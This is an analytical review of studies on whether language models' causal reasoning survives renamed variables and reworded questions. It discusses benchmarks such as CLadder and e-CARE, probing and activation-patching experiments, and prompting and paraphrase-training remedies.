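The first example in Caliper's appendix shows how the replacement can change a question. In the original, 30% of patients not assigned a drug treatment have freckles, compared with 29% of those assigned it, and the question is whether taking the assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. The altered version replaces "freckles" with X3 in the premises, but its question is about the chance of X2, which stands for "treatment".

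Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" to the original and "yes" to the altered version, and the "yes" was counted as an error. But "yes" is an understandable answer to the new question, because patients assigned the treatment were much more likely to take the drugs (59% versus 18%). The X2 could be a misprint, since the program should have used X3 in both places. If the model saw the question as printed, this example doesn't show that it relied on the word "freckles".

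The coffee question has a different fault. "Drinking" was on the list of variable names and was replaced, but "drink" was not, so the premises still mention people who "drink coffee" while the question becomes "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some altered questions are ungrammatical. They argue that grammar can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, partly because the drop disappears on the questions with invented words. That argument is weak when the models were already scoring close to chance on those questions.

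The causal graph is also missing from all three printed examples, which contain only probabilities and a question. Clarke and colleagues say that every CLadder question starts with background conditions and the structure of the graph. Yu and Zhou may have shortened their examples to save space. But if they gave the models the questions in this form, the altered versions lacked the causal structure that a perfect reasoner is supposed to use. Familiar names could help a reader guess that structure, unlike X1 and X2.

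The missing graph may not have affected the scores much. When Clarke and colleagues removed the graph, the background conditions or both from CLadder questions, the accuracy of five newer models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The missing graph still matters for the argument, because a model can't be expected to reason from a structure it hasn't been given.

A useful baseline, like the matched paraphrases of Yang and colleagues, would replace familiar names with other familiar names, such as "freckles" with "dimples". If accuracy fell much less than with placeholders, that would strengthen the case that models need meaningful names.

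### What removing every noun takes away

The largest drops came from CRASS and e-CARE, where the objection is more serious. After the replacement, Tom's copper block would become:

- **Premise:** X1 holds a X2 X3 by X4 and heats it on X5.
- **Options:** His X6 feel burnt immediately, or the X2 X3 keeps the same.

The original answer depends on copper conducting heat well, and the altered question no longer mentions copper. A reader could still choose the first option by associating "heats" with "burnt", but the test is meant to expose that sort of word association.

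Replacing the names would do more damage to the invented egg question. "A X1 dropped an X2 on a X3 X4. What would have happened if he had dropped it on a X5?" has no definite answer, because X2 might be an egg or a coin. Even a person who understands causes perfectly would lose accuracy on questions like this. Yu and Zhou give no human scores for the altered versions, and Du and colleagues' figure of 92% applies only to the original wording.

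Loss of information would also explain why the larger models' scores on e-CARE fell more than the smaller models' did. The larger models scored 13 points higher with the original names but only 6 points higher after the names were replaced. Their extra knowledge about things such as copper was of little use once the question no longer named those things.

Yu and Zhou found that models were more likely to go from a right answer to a wrong one when the program replaced more nouns. On e-CARE, an average of 22% of the models that had been right became wrong with three or four nouns replaced, and 37% with eight or more. They say this is compatible with reliance on familiar words, but it is just as compatible with the questions becoming harder for anyone to answer.

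### Which results survive

The CLadder results support the modest conclusion that the smaller models of 2024 did better with familiar names when they had to answer immediately. The results on the invented-word questions also support this. The size of the effect is less certain because some of the replacements were faulty and a follow-up by Yu found smaller drops. In that test of 1,000 CLadder questions, apparently of all kinds, four models lost between 1.0 and 2.2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. For the three models that both studies tested, the average drops across Caliper's three kinds of question were 3.6 to 4.5 points.

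The same conclusion is plausible for the nine larger models, but only for their immediate answers. Yu and Zhou instructed them to give just the answer token, which left them no room to write down the relations or do any calculation before answering. The drops on CRASS and e-CARE mostly show that answering the questions requires information in the nouns, so they are poor evidence about causal reasoning in models of any size.

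Newer models that reason first seem much less dependent on names, at least on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 (2026) with reasoning on the original CLadder sets and on new questions from the same program:

| Questions | Accuracy of GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Newly generated, ordinary stories | 94.7% |
| Invented words | 94.1% |
| Stories that contradict common sense | 95.2% |

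Neither difference from the new questions was statistically significant. If GPT-5.5 had depended on everyday beliefs about causes, the scores in the last two rows should have been lower. But these are separate sets of questions, so they don't show whether replacing the variable names would change individual answers.

A high score on CLadder doesn't show that a model reasoned about causes either. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models they tested still scored well above 50%. They suspect that recent models learned the question-writing program's patterns from public copies of CLadder. They also found that small changes could greatly affect accuracy. On one question, GPT-5.2 (2025) was right in all 100 runs, but almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

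GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% with reasoning on CounterBench, a similar set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. CounterBench has no matching version with ordinary names, so it can't show whether the abstract names caused the low score. Every commercial model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), scored between 48% and 53%. Such uniform results could also come from a problem with the prompt or the answer key.

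### People and models on abstract content

Dettki, Wu and Rehder also replaced names in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (February 2026), but their result was more favourable for one model. They compared more than 20 language models with 48 students who had done the same tasks for an earlier study. Each task described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The participant learned some of the facts and estimated how likely another was, from 0 to 100. The 11 tasks included estimating the chance that one cause was present when the effect had occurred and the other cause was absent.

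The researchers gave the models every combination of three choices, making eight conditions:

- **Content:** the original story, or one in which random ten-character strings replaced the variable names, as in "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8."
- **Distraction:** the plain text, or the text with irrelevant sentences added.
- **Prompt:** a request for just a number, or an instruction to think step by step first.

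The tasks don't specify how common or strong the causes are, so they have no single correct answers. Dettki and colleagues instead looked for patterns across a model's estimates. One pattern is explaining away, in which learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely once the effect has occurred. They measured it as

$$EA = P(C_1 \mid E, \text{not } C_2) - P(C_1 \mid E, C_2)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the causes and $E$ is the effect. To describe all of a model's estimates together, they fitted a formula for the chance of the effect:

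$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

In this formula, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are each 1 if its cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the two causes are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect.

For example, let $b = 0.1$ and both strengths be 0.8. The effect then has a 10% chance with neither cause, 82% with one and about 96% with both. If each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred, the chance that $C_1$ is present is $0.82/(0.82+0.10)$, or 89%, when $C_2$ is absent, and $0.964/(0.964+0.82)$, or 54%, when $C_2$ is present. $EA$ is therefore about 0.35.

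The students' $EA$ was about 0.1, considerably lower than most models'. Unlike most models, the students also tended to let one cause influence their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, even though the causes were independent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) showed nearly the same patterns in all eight conditions, so random strings made little difference to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025), a smaller model, varied more when asked for just a number but was much more stable when told to think step by step. Abstract content and irrelevant text affected many of the other models, especially smaller and older ones.

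Several differences between the studies could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so well. Dettki and colleagues stated every causal relation in the text, so the abstract versions removed familiar associations but none of the facts needed for the tasks. They also wrote a separate template for abstract names, which avoided broken phrases like "X2 coffee". Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason internally even when asked for only a number, while Caliper's larger models had to answer immediately.

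The measures differ too. If Gemini 2.5 Pro changed one estimate from 80 to 70, its overall pattern would barely change, whereas switching from "yes" to "no" on CLadder changes the whole score for that question. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on corrected Caliper questions, with and without reasoning, would show which of these differences matter.

The students saw only the original stories, so even this study has no human results for abstract content. Evidence from other kinds of reasoning suggests that people would find abstract content harder. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that both people and models do better on some logic problems when the content fits what they know about the world. One is the Wason selection task, a test of reasoning about rules, which is harder when the rule is arbitrary.

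The simplest way to interpret Caliper's largest drops would be to give people the altered e-CARE and CRASS questions. If people's accuracy on e-CARE also fell from 92% to around 63%, the larger models' 18-point drop would not indicate a weakness specific to models.

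## What a model's internal states show when its answer is wrong

When rewording or renaming turns a right answer wrong, the model may have lost the causal information it needs, or it may still have it but fail to use it. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes before it answers.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. It revises these lists in a series of layers. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the hidden state of the prompt's final word into a probability for every possible next word, including "yes" and "no".

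### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from hidden states. Researchers collect the states for a set of questions and label each one 1 or 0, for example according to whether the heater caused the fire. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

high when the hidden state $h$ has the label 1 and low when it has the label 0. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new questions, the property is present in the hidden states in an easily readable form.

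A property that a probe can read from a model's hidden state may still have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one recording which object caused the fire and the other recording which object the passage mentioned last. If the output depended only on the second number, a probe could read the true cause from the first while the model gave a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in a task that was not about causes and had about 50 possible answers. A probe found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong.

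A probe may also compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered correct results from the hidden states of a model that had answered wrongly, but notes that the probe might have extracted the numbers in the problem from those states and learned to do the arithmetic.

One way to check for this is a control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced. Researchers train a second probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six models seemed to read an object's colour, with the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, probably because there were only about eight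 colours.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. A common method deletes the direction $w$ that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this often fails to remove the property, because the state can encode it more than once. In one small model, a probe scored 98.7% before the deletion, and a newly trained probe scored 98.8% after it. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions was deleted instead, which shows that they depended on the information.

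### Right in the probe, wrong in the answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared a probe with the model's own yes/no answers on 80 CLadder questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. In one question, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect, trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, and applied it unchanged to the 80. They took the model's answer to be whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability.

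The table shows accuracy with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the score when a random direction replaces the trained probe. The researchers estimated the intervals for the two largest models from those of smaller ones. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Probe | Yes/no answer | Gap (points) | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9% (94–99) | 35.0% (25–46) | 61.9 | 57.1% |
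| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% (98–100) | 47.5% (36–59) | 51.9 | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8% (97–100) | 46.3% (35–58) | 52.5 | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 97.5% (95–99) | 47.5% (36–59) | 50.0 | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98.1% (96–100) | 48.7% (38–60) | 49.4 | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% (98–100) | 50.0% (39–63) | 49.4 | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% (98–100) | 52.5% (41–64) | 46.9 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% (98–100) | 48.7% (38–60) | 50.6 | 57.3% |
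| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0% (99–100) | 50.0% (39–61) | 50.0 | 58.6% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they answer yes or no. The gaps are far too large to be chance, but the yes/no scores don't fit the common-sense explanation. A model that followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, whereas a score of 50% looks like guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek answered "yes" to all 80 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B to 92.5% of them. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 53.7% on questions where common sense gives the right answer. The models probably had difficulty with CLadder's arithmetic, as they did in Caliper, whether or not the story was plausible.

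The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Its labels seem to mark which version of a paired question the model received rather than whether the correct answer was yes. A score of 99.4% fits 159 correct out of 160 prompts (both versions of all 80 questions) but no whole number out of 80. A probe could tell the versions apart by whether the question names the events in the same order as the story, without any information about the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format.

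Two other results are consistent with this shortcut. On the commonsense questions, a probe reached 98.8% by layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, which is early for a conclusion drawn from several probabilities. The control probe couldn't detect the shortcut, because both versions of a question had the same random label. The selectivity of 30 to 36 points therefore shows only that the real probe did more than memorise topics.

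Even a perfect reading of causal direction would not be enough to answer these questions. "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "smoking prevents lung cancer" have the same causal direction, from smoking to cancer, so a model can't tell from direction alone which is true.

Ding and Zhang rest their claim mainly on a more controlled test, with six groups of 24 questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B got every question right, but so did the model when it answered yes or no, so the test showed no gap between the two. When they trained the probe without two of the groups, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly. A probe can therefore fail even when the model has the information and uses it.

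The strongest evidence in the study comes from the model's answers rather than from a probe. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time on plain "Did X cause Y?" questions, where the correct answer was always yes. It was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X. The correct arrow was always option A, but a general preference for A probably doesn't explain this result, because the model chose A only 37.5% of the time when A meant "yes, X causes Y". So a wrong "no" didn't mean that the model had no information about direction. The choice between arrows is easier, though, because it rules out the possibility that neither event causes the other.

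The tests of whether the models *use* the direction are less convincing. Deleting it from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's outputs for paired questions, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. But the researchers had built the direction from the differences between such pairs, so deleting it was likely to make the outputs more alike. A method that erases all linearly readable information about the label removed only 21.6% of the difference. Pushing the hidden state along the direction did not reliably change answers.

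### Answers hidden by a threshold

A model can favour "yes" so strongly that it says "yes" every time, even if it gives "yes" a higher probability when that answer is right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested for this with the margin

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

The model answers "yes" whenever $m$ is above zero. If $m$ is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, every answer is "yes", but moving the threshold from 0 to 4 makes them all correct. Comparing the margin with a probe separates three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

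| Probe | Margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | The information reaches the output, but the threshold is in the wrong place |
| Separates right from wrong | Doesn't | The model holds the information, but it doesn't reach the output |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | No linear probe can find the information |

Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B (2025) on 1,200 logic problems, half with valid conclusions and half with invalid ones. The model answered "yes" to all of them. The researchers scored the probe and the margin by how often each ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.964 and the margin 0.887, so most of the information was already in the output probabilities. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and giving the model four worked examples raised it to 81.4%.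 In Qwen3-8B (2025), the probe beat the margin by only 0.008.

Their controls also show how easily a probe can seem to detect reasoning. When they removed the premises, the model had nothing to reason from, but a probe still scored 0.817 because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible.

These problems were about logic, not causes, but a misplaced threshold could explain part of Ding and Zhang's gap, especially for the models that always said "yes". They fitted a new threshold for Qwen2.5-7B on one version of the question, and at a margin of about −6 it perfectly separated the two kinds of question in the data used to fit it. They dismissed the resulting increase in "yes" answers as an artefact, but it might mean that the information had reached the output. Their test can't distinguish these explanations, because "yes" was always the correct answer, so any lower threshold would have raised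 the score. Adding questions whose correct answer was "no" would have shown whether the new threshold helped.

### Rewording the questions for a probe

Ding and Zhang also worded the 80 questions in five ways for Qwen2.5-7B and trained a separate probe on each wording. The last column of the table shows each probe's average accuracy on the other four wordings, calculated from their results.

| Wording | Probe | Yes/no answer | Gap (points) | Same probe on other wordings |
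|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 62.5% | 33.8 | 81.6% |
| Short | 100.0% | 56.2% | 43.8 | 69.3% |
| Passive | 98.1% | 52.5% | 45.6 | 64.2% |
| Chinese | 97.5% | 71.3% | 26.2 | 62.2% |
| Indirect | 98.1% | 61.9% | 36.2 | 58.9% |

Every probe scored above 95% on its own wording, but the probes averaged only 67.2% on other wordings, with a range from 45.0% to 95.6%. The gap was at least 30 points for four of the five. A probe that recognises direction in only one wording is weak evidence that the model represents direction in a general way. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested probes for whether a statement is true, interprets poor performance on unfamiliar wording as a sign that the model's knowledge is not robust.

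A misplaced threshold could also be responsible, this time in the probe. Four of the 20 transfer scores were exactly 50.0%, which is what a probe would get by giving the same answer to every prompt in a balanced set. Such a probe might still rank the prompts correctly. Scoring the ranking, as Villuri and colleagues did, would show whether the probe had lost the information or only needed a new threshold.

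The probe trained on the original wording scored 83.8% on the passive wording, which counts against the simplest surface explanation, that it relied only on word order. If the passive questions reversed the order of the events, as in "Is lung cancer caused by smoking?", such a probe would have got most of them wrong. The probe may have been detecting which event the question presents as the cause, which is still not the answer to the question.

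### Copying a hidden state to the renamed question

Yu designed *Vernier* to explain the accuracy drops that Caliper found when variables were renamed. Renaming might remove information that the model needs. Alternatively, the information may still be in the hidden state, but the model may read it out differently for the original and renamed versions. Yu calls this second explanation representational misalignment.

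The main intervention is activation patching:

1. Run the original question and save the hidden state of its final word, about 80% of the way through the layers.
2. Run the renamed question and replace its hidden state at the same point with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers produce an answer.

On 200 CLadder questions, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) scored 61.5% with the original names, 53.5% with placeholders and 60.5% after patching. The patch restored 7 of the 8 lost points, and 97% of the patched answers matched the model's answers to the original questions. Qwen2.5-14B (2024) recovered 3.5 of 4 lost points, and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) recovered 0.5 of 1.5. These effects are small, and the drops were not significant in Yu's larger test.

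The recovery doesn't show that the renamed question's hidden state contained the missing information, because the patch brings in a state from the original question. Accuracy would have recovered in the same way if renaming had destroyed the information completely. Yu's own control experiments on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the patch mostly carried over a finished "yes" or "no":

| Source of the copied state | Accuracy on renamed questions | Agreement with the source's answer |
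|---|---|---|
| The same question with its original names | 60.5% | 97.0% |
| A different question with the same model answer | 62.0% | 96.5% |
| A random different question | 51.0% | 93.0% |
| A different question with the opposite model answer | 41.0% | 82.5% |

Patching in a state from an unrelated question worked as well as patching in the state from the matching question, as long as the model had given both questions the same answer. The patch shows where in the network the answer has largely formed, but not what information led to it.

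Ding and Zhang's patching experiment has the same problem. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and copied in hidden states from other questions that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the states came from random questions. But they copied the states at the last layer, where only the output step remains, so the model should have repeated the other question's answer. If so, the 24 successes are pairs of questions that happened to share a correct answer.

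### How Yu chooses between the explanations

Yu's other evidence comes from training a model on both versions of each question and checking what changes. Yu reasons that if renaming had removed the information, training could close the gap only through a shortcut or by making the model worse on the original questions. If the model had held the information but misread it, accuracy should rise on both versions, and the model's hidden states for the two versions should become more alike while still showing which story each question came from.

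Qwen2.5-7B mostly fitted the misalignment account. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% on the original questions and from 54.5% to 89.3% on the renamed ones, and the hidden states for the two versions became more similar. Yu trained a probe to identify which of 12 groups of variable names a question used, then tested it on the renamed questions. The probe's accuracy rose from 48.0% before the model's training to 69.5% afterwards.

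The probe's result is good evidence that renaming did not erase every trace of the story, but the probe identifies only the topic, not the cause or the answer. It could recognise a story from its numbers or from leftover words, such as the "coffee" that Caliper's program failed to replace. The gains in accuracy don't show that the model already held the information either, because the training used 1,500 CLadder questions with their answers. The model could have learned from these how to solve such questions, or picked up patterns in how the program writes them.

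Yu counts the result for Phi-3-mini (2024) as evidence against misalignment in that model. Its accuracy gap closed mainly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 58.5% to 55.0%, and its hidden states became no more alike. Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed the tests, but Qwen2.5-3B passed.

Yu also looked for one fixed correction that would turn the hidden state of any renamed question into that of its original. Adding the average difference between the two left Qwen2.5-7B's gap unchanged, and a more flexible correction lowered its accuracy on renamed questions from 54% to 48%. If renaming had only shifted the model's yes/no threshold, adding the average difference should have helped. Its failure suggests the effect of renaming depends on the question, which could be true whether the information was lost or misread.

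### A test on the answers that changed

Among these results, the changes in output are the best reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof of missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right arrow after failing the yes/no question, and four worked examples made Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers mostly right. Neither result depends on interpreting a hidden state. But both come from small open models, and none of the probing studies covers the strongest models of 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the probing on a model whose developer keeps its hidden states private.

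A more direct test would use only questions that a model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The researchers would train a probe on the correct answers to other questions, with "yes" and "no" equally common for each order of events. They would then apply the probe to the wrongly answered versions, using wordings absent from its training data. If the probe gave the right answer but the margin did not, the model would probably hold information that never reached its output. If the margin also gave the right answer, the error would come from the threshold.

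Even if a probe could detect which event caused which from a model's internal states, that would not show that the model can reason causally. The model could represent that the heater caused the fire and still be unable to work out whether the house would have burned with the heater off. To answer that, it would have to combine what it represents about the heater with facts about what else could have started a fire.

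## Prompting and training models to withstand rewording

If a model has the information to answer a question correctly but fails when somebody rewords it, better instructions or further training might help, and researchers have tried both. A convincing remedy has to work on kinds of rewording that the instructions or training didn't include, and it should raise accuracy as well as consistency. The model must also still change its answer when the meaning of the question changes.

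### Eight small questions instead of one

Google DeepMind's *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (December 2024) introduced PC-SUBQ, a prompting method for Corr2Cause problems, in which a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. PC-SUBQ splits each problem into eight fixed subquestions that follow the Peter–Clark (PC) algorithm. The algorithm connects every pair of variables with an edge, removes the edges between independent variables, and then determines the direction of the remaining edges.

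The table shows the eight subquestions applied to the problem in which A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The claim is that A directly causes C.

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Which edges connect every pair of variables? | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| 2. Which edges remain after removing those between independent variables? | A–C, B–C |
| 3. Which paths have exactly two edges? | A–C–B |
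| 4. In which of these paths do the two ends have no edge between them? | A–C–B |
| 5. In which of those should both arrows point at the middle? | A → C ← B |
| 6. What does the graph look like with these arrows? | A → C, B → C |
| 7. Can any remaining edge get an arrow? | None remain |
| 8. Does the claim hold in this graph? | Yes, A → C is in it |

The fifth step determines the direction of the edges, because an arrow from C to A or B would make A and B correlate. If the premise had instead said that A and B correlate but become independent once C is known, three graphs would fit: A → C → B, B → C → A, and A ← C → B. The edges would therefore have no arrows, and the claim would be invalid.

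Each subquestion comes with worked examples and the answers to earlier subquestions, but not the reasoning behind those answers. Each problem takes 16 calls to the model, two per subquestion.

With ordinary worked examples that included reasoning, PaLM 2 L (2023) had an F1 of 0.30 on 2,246 test questions. PC-SUBQ raised its F1 to 0.64, with an accuracy of 88.7%, about 4 points better than answering "invalid" every time. PC-SUBQ also gave the best F1 for Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Ultra 1.0, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo (all 2023), and it did better than simply telling the model to apply the PC algorithm.

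PaLM 2 was almost always right on problems with two, three or four variables and did worse with five or six. The good results on small problems are less impressive because all the test claims about two or four variables were invalid, so a model that rejected every claim would have got those right. The three-variable problem in the table also appears among the worked examples.

Some of the worked examples use too narrow a rule for deciding whether A influences D through other variables. The rule requires a single variable with an arrow from A and an arrow to D. The chain A → B → C → D has no such variable, so a model that followed the rule would wrongly reject the claim that A influences D indirectly.

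### Rewording the prompt

PC-SUBQ should withstand a reworded claim because its first seven subquestions use only the premise. New wording in the claim can cause an error only at the eighth.

The researchers tested this by rewording the prompts and leaving the test questions unchanged. PaLM 2's score did not fall when the prompts used different letters for the variables, and it fell only slightly when they described the causal relations in different words. Comparing these results with those of the fine-tuned Corr2Cause models is reasonable, because those models were also tested on wording that differed from their training data, but a flip rate can't be calculated from the comparison.

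The original and paraphrased wordings also seem to be reversed. The standard PC-SUBQ prompts use sentences that Jin and colleagues listed as replacements, such as "A and B together cause some other variable(s)", while the "paraphrased" prompts use the sentences they listed as originals. The test questions are grouped by four wordings, including "directly affect" and "together cause", which also match the replacements. If so, PaLM 2's 0.64 should be compared with the fine-tuned models' scores on reworded questions, which were between 52 and 67 out of 100, rather than with their original scores of over 90.

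PaLM 2 also gave the expected answers to GPT-4's two everyday stories, about ice cream and junk food, although the worked examples contained only letters. The junk food story is a doubtful success, because GPT-4 had left out the statement that the system was closed. The PC algorithm assumes that no unmentioned factor is involved, and a model following the eight steps will give the same answer whether or not the text supports that assumption. Fixed steps can therefore make a model more consistent while making it less likely to detect that a necessary condition is missing.

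### Drawing a graph before answering

In *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), Sun and colleagues used two steps instead of eight. The model first listed the variables and their relations as a graph, in a format that a program enforced. It then received the graph along with the question and answered yes or no. The graph showed which variables correlate but not the causal directions, so the model still had to work those out.

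With this method, the F1 of Qwen3-32B (2025) rose from 32.7 to 48.3, but its accuracy slipped from 78.4% to 78.2%. The published rates fit a test with 180 valid and 982 invalid claims, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

| Qwen3-32B | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 61 of 180 | 132 of 982 |
| Graph first | 118 of 180 | 191 of 982 |

Drawing the graph led the model to accept 57 more valid claims and 59 more invalid ones. False positives therefore increased, although Sun and colleagues describe the method as substantially reducing them. The gain in F1 is real, since finding valid claims is the hard part of this task, but part of it comes from the model answering "yes" more often.

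Qwen2.5-32B (2024) improved less, from 19.5 to 24.7. Its two scores don't seem to cover the same questions, because the rates imply 139 valid claims in the first run and 180 in the second.

A graph can also be written in different ways. Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B the same undirected edge in three notations, and its F1 was 33.2, 36.2 and 32.1. The model accepted 34 of 67 valid claims with the best notation and 30 with each of the other two, a difference that chance could easily explain. Still, converting a problem from sentences into a graph leaves the need to check whether the notation matters. Sun and colleagues also note that unusual phrasing can disrupt the construction of the graph, and errors in the graph carry over into the answer.

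### Training on several wordings

A more obvious remedy is to train a model on reworded questions. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) reworded SQuAD questions to make two test sets, and several leading models scored significantly lower on both. Gan and Ng then trained a separate model to write paraphrases, so that developers could retrain question-answering models on its output without human work.

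Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, used human paraphrases instead. They started from decaNLP, a collection of ten language tasks, each posed as a question. In seven of the tasks the question has a fixed form, such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" Paid workers reworded these seven questions, and the researchers rejected about a fifth of the attempts because they weren't paraphrases. They kept 100 paraphrases for each task, 70 for training and 30 for testing, and called the new collection PQ-decaNLP.

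The table adds up the scores on the seven tasks, so the maximum is 700.

| Model | Trained on | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQAN (2018) | Original wording | 385.1 | 245.0 |
| MQAN (2018) | Paraphrases | 392.6 | 370.9 |
| T5-base (2020) | Original wording | 430.8 | 388.7 |
| T5-base (2020) | Paraphrases | 412.4 | 403.2 |

The training recovered most of the accuracy that MQAN had lost on reworded questions and slightly improved its accuracy on the originals. T5, which had lost less from rewording, gained 14.5 points on the reworded questions but lost 18.4 on the originals. The gap between its two scores therefore narrowed mainly because it did worse on the original questions. If only that gap were reported, the training would look like a clear success.

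MQAN's worst failure was in judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, where its score fell from 86.4 to 23.4 after rewording, well below chance. Many of the paraphrases put "negative" before "positive". When the researchers restored the original order, the score rose by 38.2 points, which suggests that MQAN had learned the positions of the two words rather than their meanings. After training on paraphrases, it scored 84.6.

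Hudson and Al Moubayed also tried to teach the models about paraphrase in general by adding a task in which they either judged whether two sentences meant the same or wrote a paraphrase. MQAN learned to recognise paraphrases fairly well, with an F1 of 85.7, but adding the judging task lowered its total on the reworded questions from 245.0 to 172.1. One version of the writing task raised MQAN's total to 268.4, while T5 did slightly worse with every version. A model can therefore learn to recognise that two questions mean the same and still answer them differently.

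The test paraphrases were new to the models but came from the same pool as the training ones, so the study doesn't show how the models would handle a kind of rewording that the workers never used.

### Making the model restate the question

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained newer models to restate a question before answering it. The questions came from four multiple-choice collections covering general knowledge and mathematics, and were not specifically about causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) each reworded every question, which gave three versions including the original.

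Llama 3.1 8B (2024) then answered each version eight times, with the options in a different order each time. A version counted as "perfectly correct" only if all eight answers were right. Choi kept the 10,274 questions for which one or two of the three versions passed this test. The collection therefore concentrates on questions whose wording affected Llama's performance, and its scores don't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

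To measure consistency, Choi took the model's accuracy on each of the three versions and calculated their standard deviation. The score, called XParaCon, averages these deviations over all $n$ questions and puts the result on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{SD}_i\right)$$

If a model is always right on two versions of a question and right half the time on the third, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the three is about 0.24. An average standard deviation of 0.24 gives a score of about 2.1, and halving that average adds one point. A model that got every answer wrong would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinitely high score.

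Choi fine-tuned only three small models, using each question in its original form and in a paraphrase. The instructions were to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. The last column gives the score of a larger model from the same family without this fine-tuning.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | After | XParaCon before | After | Larger model |
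|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | General | 80.2% | 82.1% | 2.85 | 2.92 | 3.14 (30B) |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | Maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.49 | 4.86 | 4.03 (30B) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | General | 69.7% | 73.5% | 2.66 | 2.85 | 3.12 (24B) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | Maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 2.73 | 2.62 | 3.44 (24B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | General | 78.1% | 79.8% | 2.19 | 2.63 | 3.22 (70B) |
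| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 1.92 | 2.32 | 3.11 (70B) |

Accuracy and consistency both rose in four of the six rows. In the other two, Llama became more consistent at maths but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

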